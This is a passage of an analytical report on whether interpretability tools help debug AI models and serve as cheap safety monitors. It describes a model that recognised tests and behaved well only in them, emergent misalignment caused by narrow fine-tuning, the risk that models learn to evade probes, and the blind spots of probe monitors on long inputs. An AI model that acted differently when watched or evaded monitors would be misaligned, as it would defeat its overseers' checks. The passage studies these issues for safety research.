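A third reader made the better objection that no black-box test can tell a safe model from a dangerous one if both give identical answers on every test. This is logically correct, and testers in that position would need evidence from inside the model. It doesn't follow that today's tools can provide that evidence, and Nanda's claim was about whether the tools would be reliable enough.

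Nanda was considering systems far more intelligent than people and a demanding standard of reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that black-box methods can meet that standard either. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". For less powerful systems, Nanda would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence. He thought that reading a model's reasoning was probably an easier place to start, though some of his readers doubted that future models would reason in words.

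Nanda still recommended interpretability tools for some uses, including debugging strange behaviour. Engineers can test an unreliable tool's hypotheses by other means, so the tool doesn't have to be right every time. His argument therefore barely weakens the commercial case for debugging tools, but it badly weakens the claim that the same tools could certify a model as honest.

### Why good sales might not mean safer AI

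Together, the critics' points give a reason to doubt that commercial success would bring safety with it. Buyers pay to fix faults they can see. Suppose a support chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a day and replies in the wrong language in one of every 200. Customers would notice those 500 bad replies a day, and the engineers would know a repair had worked when the complaints stopped. Now suppose the same model would sabotage a customer's records under conditions that arise once in several years. Without complaints, nobody would budget for a fix or be able to tell whether a tool had removed the fault. Vendors will improve their tools on wrong-language replies, where they have customers and can measure progress.

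The assumption that skill with everyday faults doesn't carry over to rare and hidden ones is doubtful. Some of that skill surely does, because the same engineers, software and access to models serve both purposes. Google DeepMind's team welcomes tools that real users adopt, even without a clear route to making much more powerful AI safe, because learning whether people will use their work is such useful feedback. But engineers can check their answers in everyday debugging and may not be able to when a model conceals a fault, so good sales would show only that the tools work on faults where somebody can check the answer.

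Better debugging may also speed up the development of more capable AI. Segerie warned in 2023 that the knowledge gained from interpretability would be easier to use for capability than for oversight. One of his examples was the logit lens, a way to read a model's provisional answer from its intermediate layers. Other researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster. Segerie has since said he was probably wrong about the danger of publishing such research.

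The commercial version of this worry is harder to dismiss because it follows from the reasons developers would buy the tools. They would pay for faster debugging because it gives them better models sooner. If explanations also open up high-stakes work, as Amodei hopes, AI will make more decisions in which a mistake could do serious harm. This improves safety only if explanations reduce the risk of each decision by a larger factor than they increase the number of decisions.

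Finally, a partial tool can make people overconfident. Barez and colleagues list this among the risks of the field, and the saliency maps that looked equally convincing on a partly randomised network show how it can happen. Suppose ordinary tests catch 70 of 100 dangerous models, so developers release the other 30, and a new internal scan catches 60 of the 100. If developers use both methods, and the scan also catches 60% of the models that the tests miss, they release only 12. If they trust the scan so much that they drop the tests, they release 40, which is more than they would without the scan. If the scan catches only models that the tests also catch, developers who use both still release 30.

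So a tool that misses a lot can still be well worth having if it misses different problems than the other checks do and doesn't replace them. The critics are right that false confidence is a danger, but it comes from how people use the result. A company with a release date to meet would be tempted to treat a clean scan as a reason to skip the slower tests.

### Google DeepMind's middle position

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with disappointing results on several practical tasks, and have since given up trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. They now start with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. They then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models and that would show progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including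 prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to check after two weeks whether they have found anything they can verify.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one describing a test and one describing a conversation with a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The paper calls such methods "incredibly stupid", as a compliment.

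The subtraction might have caused some of the misbehaviour as well as revealing it, if the difference between the prompts also carried ideas about behaving badly. Google DeepMind's team don't think this happened, and they couldn't think of another method they would expect to work better. More realistic tests are the obvious alternative, but they are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise AI-written text.

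This is the best counterexample to the claim that interpretability is never the best tool, and it comes from researchers who agree with much of the criticism. Interpretability was also close to indispensable here, since the developer's tests had stopped working and no simpler fix was apparent. But the example offers little to a company that sells interpretability tools, because the method needed only two prompts and a subtraction, which a developer's own staff can manage.

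By the team's advice, a firm choosing tools can sensibly try the cheap methods and buy the expensive one if it does better on a task the firm cares about. The team also no longer consider white-box methods inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. Coming from this team, that should give pause to an auditor who assumes that evidence from inside a model must be better.

The rule depends on choosing a good task. The team warn that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", and then miss any model that lies more carefully.

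Some critics think the position gives up too much. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. The team accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that white-box research has overheads that black-box research avoids, so if everyone judges the two by the same measure, the work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

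That complaint matters more to safety researchers than to businesses, which can ignore it because they want results and have no particular need to understand the model. Nobody yet has a good measure of the failures safety researchers worry about most, so a method that would help with those failures could lose every comparison that can be run today.

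## Whether looking inside a model helps to find and fix faults

Supporters and critics of interpretability tools come closest to agreeing on debugging, a use that even Nanda recommends. It is still unclear how much the tools add to what engineers can already do by reading transcripts and retraining.

Whether looking inside a model helps depends on the task, because a method that is good at detecting faults can be useless for repairing them. Detection means learning that a model has a fault. Diagnosis means finding its cause, inside the model or in its training data. Repair means stopping the fault without causing new ones.

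### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the evidence on debugging comes from sparse autoencoders. To build one, researchers freeze a finished model, choose one of its layers and record the activations there while the model reads a large amount of text. They then train a network with two halves. The encoder turns the activations *x* for one token into a much longer list *a*, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary:

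$$a = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

Here *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and *σ* is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in *a* therefore shows how strongly a feature is present, with zero for absent. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

$$\hat{x} = aW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Each row of the decoder's table is the direction of one feature. If only the features for Chinese and for cooking are active, with strengths of 8 and 3, the decoder adds together 8 times the Chinese direction, 3 times the cooking direction, and the constants.

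Training adjusts both halves to make a loss as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues give the standard form:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the features, multiplied by *λ*, a number the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every token, and nobody could interpret the result. A large *λ* leaves few features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. *Qwen-Scope* enforces sparsity more directly, by keeping only the strongest features for each token.

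The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful. Recognisable concepts emerge because the network has to describe each token with few parts, and they don't always emerge cleanly. The usual defects listed by Zhang and colleagues include features that never activate and broad features that crowd out more specific ones. The rebuilt activations are also never exact, and small errors can grow as later layers process them. The amount of training is another obstacle, since each layer needs its own autoencoder. The Qwen Team trained autoencoders for every layer of seven models, and Alibaba Cloud says the training used half a billion tokens of text.

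Steering uses the same directions. Engineers replace the activations *h* with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* is the strength of the change, negative if they want to weaken the feature. If *α* is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model writes nonsense.

### One debugging job from start to finish

Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned a model to give wrong health advice, and it became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with health. When training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general, the effect is called emergent misalignment. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how the researchers looked for the cause.

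The researchers first collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one malicious and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, a difference between the two answers is more likely to come from the fault than from the topic.

Next they looked for features that pushed the model towards the bad answers. The direct method would be to reset each feature to its usual level and see how much less likely the malicious answer became, but their dictionary had about two million features and each would need a separate run. They used calculus to estimate all the effects together:

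$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((x-\bar{x})\cdot d\big)$$

Here *x* is the model's activations on the prompt, *x̄* is their average over many ordinary prompts, and *g* is the rate at which the loss on a given answer changes with the activations. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. A feature gets a high score only if it is unusually active on this prompt and increasing its activation further would make the answer more likely.

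Suppose a feature is 5 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the malicious answer by 0.02. The feature's score for that answer is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so resetting it to its average would make the answer about 10% less likely. If each extra unit also raises the loss on the acceptable answer by 0.01, the score for that answer is −0.05, and the difference between the two scores is 0.15. The researchers averaged these differences over the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

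A high score is only an estimate, so the researchers tested causation by steering, which meant weakening each feature in the faulty model and strengthening it in a healthy one. GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of the 100 features changed the behaviour in the expected direction, more than in a comparison list of 100 chosen only by how much each feature's activity differed between the two models. The top feature responds to provocative political writing, and strengthening it produced a 53% increase in misalignment. The same feature ranked first when the researchers repeated the exercise on a model with a different fault, endorsing users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

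Dupré la Tour and Mossing diagnose the fault but do not repair it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), reports a repair for the same kind of fault. A copy of GPT-4o had started giving malicious responses after training on insecure computer code, and further training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to correct it.

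When they retested the model, misalignment on the original test had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. On a broader set of prompts, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps of training, so an engineer who repeated only the original test would have concluded too early that the model was fixed. The researchers also tried retraining on correct health advice instead of secure code. This nearly removed the general misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

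The repair was ordinary retraining and did not use the autoencoder. An engineer who knew only that the problem began after the model was trained on insecure code might well have tried the same thing.

### What the diagnosis adds

Wang and colleagues compared the average activity of 2.1 million features before and after the model was trained on bad advice, using 44 test prompts. They steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were related to sarcasm. The researchers concluded that the model had learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the nasty ones. This would explain why a narrow fault spreads,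 because such a character behaves badly on every subject.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in four open-weight models, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in healthy models, and steering the other way brought faulty models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that features for a helpful assistant weaken during the training that causes misalignment, and that these features also affect the behaviour.

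This is the best evidence that looking inside a model can explain a fault. The researchers altered the suspected cause in both directions, and a second group confirmed the result on other models. Still, the case was easy in ways that Wang and colleagues admit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that triggered it, and could use a grader to detect it. They could also compare the model before and after brief training. GPT-4o was a commercial product, but the researchers had planted these faults in copies of it.

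Reading a model's written reasoning, a black-box method, also gave a strong hint. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, so a reader could have guessed at the explanation without an autoencoder. OpenAI describes reading such reasoning as useful, but warns that it may not stay useful and that many models don't write any.

The more valuable result for a business is probably that watching the toxic persona feature would have alerted a developer to misalignment before the usual tests did. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data in varying proportions. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the tests showed no misalignment until the proportion reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

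The researchers had chosen that feature because they already knew about the fault. When they ranked features without using the misalignment tests, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones still came in the top 100, but somebody would have had to read the list and recognise them as trouble. Inspecting the data takes less work. If 5% of the examples are bad, a person who reads 100 at random will see at least one bad example more than 99% of the time. They are less certain to recognise it, since subtly wrong medical advice looks a lot like good advice.

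### Repairs that use the features

The Qwen Team's feature-guided retraining adds a second term to the training loss to penalise the Chinese-language features whenever they rise above their usual level in text that isn't Chinese. The method narrowly beat its rivals at reducing unwanted Chinese in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model are better. Ordinary retraining on the larger dataset left unwanted Chinese in 0.81% of answers. The better of the two rival methods reduced this to 0.53%, and the feature-guided method reduced it to 0.22%. Unwanted Korean disappeared entirely. The advantage for Chinese was much smaller on the larger model, which is discouraging for buyers, although two models are too few to show a trend. The repair also lowered the larger model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about two points compared with ordinary retraining,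 while the rival methods lowered them by more than one point each.

Models occasionally get stuck and write the same passage again and again. To find the features involved, the team compared the activations for a repeated word at its first and last appearances. Strengthening these features made normal answers repetitive, and weakening them reduced the repetition. But the same features were active when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied out the choices in a multiple-choice test, so suppressing them in training could have damaged behaviour that people want.

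The team used them to cause failures deliberately instead. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question and training favours those that score well. Endless repetition rarely appears among these answers, so the model gets little training against it. The team steered one answer in each group towards repetition, and the model learned to avoid it. Across three model sizes, repetition fell quickly to a very low level, while the usual training reduced it only modestly. The team did not test a simpler source of bad examples, such as a script that copies a sentence fifty times.

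Earlier, they had tried the reverse, steering the model towards correct answers so that it could learn from them. This failed because steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps, and it sometimes made the text less fluent.

Researchers can also use the features to find gaps in the training data. The team looked for safety-related features that their existing examples never activated, and had a language model write new examples to fill the gaps. Training on 4,000 real and 4,000 targeted synthetic examples gave 77.75% accuracy on a safety test, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples and 72% when the synthetic examples were untargeted. Training on 120,000 real examples gave 78.75%.

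Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly fifteenfold gain in data efficiency from this method, which matches the ratio of 120,000 to 8,000. The claim depends on a rather erratic comparison, in which 40,000 real examples did worse than 8,000. The gain in accuracy also came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded 24% of the time with the targeted data and 22% with the same amount of real data. A company would welcome fewer needless refusals, but its safety team might not consider that a safety improvement.

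Developers run their models through many benchmarks, and near-duplicate questions add to the cost of testing. The Qwen Team also used the features to measure this redundancy. They recorded which features each question activated and how quickly further questions stopped activating new features. They then compared this measure with one that takes much more computation, based on how well small samples of a benchmark rank a set of models. Across 17 benchmarks and 26 versions of a model, the two measures put the benchmarks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

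They found, for example, that 63% of the features activated by GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were also activated by MATH, a set of competition problems, while only 10% of MATH's features appeared in GSM8K. They suggest that a developer who uses MATH can drop GSM8K. This could save money when ranking models, but it is less helpful for debugging, because a smaller set of questions is less likely to reveal a rare fault. They did not check whether simply comparing the questions' wording would work as well.

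All of this work consists of experiments on Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* does not describe any repair Alibaba made to a model its customers were using.

### Hallucinations and Goodfire's 58%

Goodfire's claim to have cut hallucinations by 58% comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Despite the title, the method uses probes rather than a sparse autoencoder.

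The researchers asked the model long factual questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check each claim in its answers with a web search. They trained probes on the results. One probe marks where a claim begins and ends, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. When that chance is high, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

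If the original model made 100 false claims, the full system would leave 42. Ten of the 58 disappear because the retrained model makes fewer mistakes, and another 13 because the system corrects or retracts them. The other 35 disappear because the corrections stay in the text as the model continues writing, which leads to fewer errors in the rest of the answer. A company that ran the retrained model without the probes would therefore get a reduction of 10% instead of 58%.

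Some of the benefit needs no retraining. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and with corrections inserted as it wrote. The best result also required the system to generate 32 attempts at each correction and choose among them, which adds to the cost of every answer.

The probes still caught only 56% of the retrained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The model corrected 22% of the false claims they caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Out of every 100 false claims, then, the model corrected about 12, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24, and the probes missed 44.

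The probes selected corrections better than a black-box method did. When the researchers had Gemma grade its own corrections in words and chose the best of 256 attempts by those grades, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when they chose by the probes. The activations evidently contained information about a correction's quality that the grades did not.

Using probes was also cheaper. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The lower figure covers only the rewards, and Goodfire still needed Gemini to label the examples used to train the probes. Nobody ran the training with rewards from Gemini, so it is unknown whether that would have removed more hallucinations.

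Gemini also graded the final results, so a systematic error in its judgement could have helped the system at both stages. The researchers checked samples by hand for this. They also ruled out the possibility that the retrained model did better simply by making fewer claims, since it averaged 63.4 per answer and the original 63.6. Using internal signals as rewards might teach a model to evade the probes, a risk that matters more for safety than for this experiment.

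Prasad and colleagues have the best evidence that white-box tools can help fix faults, at least while the probes keep running alongside the model, but this evidence supports a smaller claim than the headline suggests.

### When a probe finds the danger and steering doesn't help

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether engineers can use information from inside a model to improve its answers. The test used 400 short medical cases, of which 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 were benign. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and the others were real messages from patients' records with identifying details removed. Three doctors judged each case, and a language model then read it and recommended what to do.

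Both models missed more than half of the 144 hazards. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 built-in concepts, detected 51 (35%), and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65 (45%).

A probe on Qwen's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 98.2%. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would get 50% and a perfect probe 100%. With 144 hazardous and 256 benign cases, a probe at 98.2% would put about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs in the wrong order.

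The researchers then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards. In Steerling, they changed the strength of concepts linked to the hazard. In Qwen, they set 20 sparse autoencoder features to the levels typical of detected hazards. They also tried two similar methods in Qwen, which they call activation patching and truthfulness steering. Both add the average difference between Qwen's activations on detected and missed hazards to its activations, but they do so at different, neighbouring layers.

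| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: truthfulness steering, high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In the cases that doctors wrote, changing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and both harmed a larger share of cases than they helped. Changing the autoencoder features affected no outcomes, although the researchers had found 3,695 associated with hazards. Truthfulness steering did best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a lower strength, it corrected five missed hazards and lost five detected ones, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven.

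Basu and colleagues conclude that the model's activations encode the danger almost perfectly, but that current methods can't make the model act on that information. Both claims need qualifying.

The AUROC probably overstates how much medical information the activations contain. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would score about 83%. A probe on the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored 96%, which means that much of the signal must come from the wording. The researchers also subtract the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98.2% to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 98.2% is how often the probe ranks a hazardous case above a benign one, and the 45% is the share of hazards that the model reported.

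The measured detection rate was too low. A program counted a hazard as recognised if Qwen's answer contained phrases such as "call your doctor", but it missed answers that said "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised the rate from 45% to 73%, which means Qwen had recognised about half of the 79 supposedly missed hazards that the researchers were trying to correct. The researchers calculated their steering direction from the difference between cases counted as detected and missed, so it may partly reflect two ways of phrasing the same advice.

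Their sparse autoencoder was also poor. No ready-made one existed for this model, so they trained their own on 62,662 sets of activations, about an eight-thousandth of what the Qwen Team used. It was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active for each token, compared with 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope*. They set the chosen features to normal levels or twice those levels, whereas Wang and colleagues increased the strength for each feature until the answers were almost incoherent.

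Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers undo a change made at a single layer, but this can't always happen, since OpenAI drastically changed its models' behaviour by steering at one layer. The choice of feature may matter more. A feature can be strongly associated with hazards but have little effect on what the model writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work that uses features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model.

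Both models are small by current standards, and the study covered a single task and tested only interventions on a running model, not retraining. It therefore doesn't show that white-box tools can't correct such errors. But the result fits the Qwen Team's failure to steer a model towards correct answers, and there is a plausible reason for both. Engineers can use the same adjustment every time to strengthen or weaken properties of a whole answer, such as malice, sarcasm or the use of Chinese, but medical judgement depends on the patient. Constantly steering a model towards urgency may catch some missed hazards, but it may also send healthy people to hospital, and the reported results don't include the number of benign cases that became false alarms.

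Simpler methods compete with steering even for the kind of change that suits it. A Stanford commentary on the field's critics cites AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

The researchers' most practical suggestion is to stop trying to make the model correct itself and instead run a probe beside it that sends suspicious cases to a person. The probe would only have to detect the hazard, but somebody would first have to show that it works on real messages. Only 12 of the real messages in this study contained a hazard.

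### The promise of speed

Companies that sell these tools promise faster debugging, but none of these studies timed engineers with and without them. Wang and colleagues come closest. They report making faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler ways of analysing activations, but they give no times. Both approaches are white-box, so the comparison doesn't help a manager decide whether to look inside the model at all. Goodfire believes Silico sped up its own research, but it sells the tool, so its view isn't independent evidence.

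This method takes considerable work. An engineer has to collect matched failures and successes, rank the features, steer the model with a hundred or more of them, grade the answers and work out what the important features mean. AI agents can now do much of this, which lowers the cost, but they can also read transcripts and rewrite prompts, which was all the Gemini shutdown case needed.

Debugging this way costs less if a suitable autoencoder already exists. Users of the Qwen models that the team covered can download one, but other firms would have to train their own or pay someone to do it. They may not need a new one after every update. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on text from GPT-4o's original training, then used it on many fine-tuned versions of the model. They expect this to work less well after longer and broader training, because the model's activations will have changed more.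 A developer that often makes small adjustments to one model could therefore spread the cost over many debugging jobs, while a firm with a single fault to fix would bear the full cost for that one repair.

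## Probes as cheap monitors in running products

Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe beside the model and sending suspicious cases to a person. This requires less of a white-box tool than debugging does. But a monitor has to check every conversation, so its cost matters a great deal.

The obvious alternative is a second language model that reads and judges each conversation. This can work well, but the firm pays to run two models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first safeguard of this kind, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it protected. A monitor as capable as the main model could double that cost.

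### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Suppose there are only three activations: 2, −1 and 0.5. Their weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and the constant is −0.5. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, adding the constant gives 1, and the formula turns this into a probability of 0.73 that the text is harmful.

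Training finds the weights and the constant. The Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) used about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Half were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons and half were harmless. The loss is −log *p* for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes increase it the most. A harmful prompt that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3.

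A prompt contains many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining them. The researchers first averaged the activations over the whole prompt. They also tried scoring each token, keeping a running average that weighted the latest score and the previous average equally, and using its highest value. The plain average did worse than the smallest language model they tested as a classifier. The running average did about as well as, or slightly better than, a classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model.

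Probes need little computation because they reuse activations that the main model already computes to answer the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) works through an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. The probe can also run while the model is writing, so the user doesn't wait for it.

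Only the party that runs the main model gets this discount. Anyone else would have to compute a set of activations first.

### Thresholds, false alarms and cascades

Somebody has to decide how high a probe's score must be to trigger action. A low threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Harmful requests are rare, so even a good probe produces mostly false alarms.

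Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones. A product that refused every flagged exchange would refuse about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) quantify this trade-off in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they chose a threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. A business that handles medical records or payments might choose quite different weights.

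A cascade is a way to avoid some of this trade-off. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With a probe score *s* and two thresholds, the rule is:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model. If *f* is the share of cases that it sees, the average cost of checking one exchange is

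$$C = C_{probe} + f\,C_{model}$$

The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the total cost is nearly proportional to *f*, the fraction of inputs sent to the language model. A cascade that sends 8% of inputs to the language model costs about a twelfth as much as sending it every input.

Cunningham and Peng's team found that a cascade was more accurate than the language model alone in some tests, and they think this is because the two classifiers make different mistakes. The probe clears many harmless prompts that the larger model would have flagged. But prompts the probe clears never reach the larger model, so it can't correct the probe's misses.

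### Google's probes for Gemini

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for a monitor to detect because a request to exploit a flaw looks much like a request to find and fix one. Kramár and Engels's team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models told to classify the same prompts. The team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of examples.

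| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues call its performance better than the language models' in one place and "comparable" in another. "Comparable" is fairer, because Flash and Pro both had lower overall errors and the uncertainty is wide. The probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71% error), the cheapest of the three language models.

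On a million harmless requests like those in the test, the probe would flag 7,000 and Flash would flag 3,000, a difference that would matter in a product. This is a good reason to use the probe in a cascade. When the researchers used Flash for the uncertain cases, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade used Flash about 8% of the time, and it rose with more frequent use. Here too the error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

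The simple probe seemed adequate on short prompts but was nearly useless on long inputs, and this is the study's most useful warning. Developers had usually tested probes on short prompts, but the long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short harmful passage in a long input hardly changes the result.

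Taking the single highest score instead causes the opposite problem. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a 900,000-token input has about a 59% chance of setting off at least one. One design that relied on the highest scores flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. The selected probe compromises by averaging the scores within each stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and then taking the highest average. One odd token is less likely to trigger it, and harmless text elsewhere in a long document doesn't dilute the score of a harmful paragraph.

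Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, found a cheaper alternative after trying about 2,500 probe designs. The best design had an error of 2.53% after training only on short inputs, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long ones.

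Google has since drawn on these findings to put probes for detecting misuse into the public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, though, and live traffic will differ from those sets in ways nobody planned for. The researchers also acknowledge that their improvements do little against determined attackers who adapt to the defence. Language-model monitors have the same weakness, so a company that uses either needs other safeguards as well.

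### Anthropic's cascade and a million exchanges

Anthropic's first safeguard used separate language models to check prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's newer system first uses a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer, then sends suspicious exchanges to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

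Anthropic ran the system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to see how much it would flag. At the reported rates, for every million exchanges the probe checked, it would pass about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would refuse 500. The classifier therefore clears about 99 of every 100 exchanges it receives. A product that relied on the probe alone at that threshold would refuse about 55,000 exchanges instead of 500.

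Cunningham and Wei's team developed this design in steps and measured the compute required at each step. The table's last column converts their refusal rates into refusals per million.

| System | Computing cost, first safeguard = 100 | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | 100 | 730 |
| One larger classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 380 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 360 |
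| Cascade with a probe in front | 3.5 | 500 |

The headline reduction in compute, more than 40-fold from 150 to 3.5, is relative to an intermediate design that used more compute than the original safeguard. Relative to the original, the reduction is about 29-fold.

Using a probe as the first stage of the cascade accounts for roughly an eightfold saving. In the version with two language models, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and more than three quarters of that goes on the first stage, which reads every exchange. A probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls to about 0.055. The rest of the 40-fold saving came from using a cascade at all, from newer models and from ordinary engineering.

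The improvement in refusals is less clear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38% (3,800 refusals per million) for the original safeguard. But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic describes as refusals of harmless queries. On production traffic, the original type of safeguard refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is from 730 refusals per million to 500. Both intermediate designs refused fewer than 500 per million, so although the safeguard needs much less compute with the probe, there is no sign that the probe reduced refusals.

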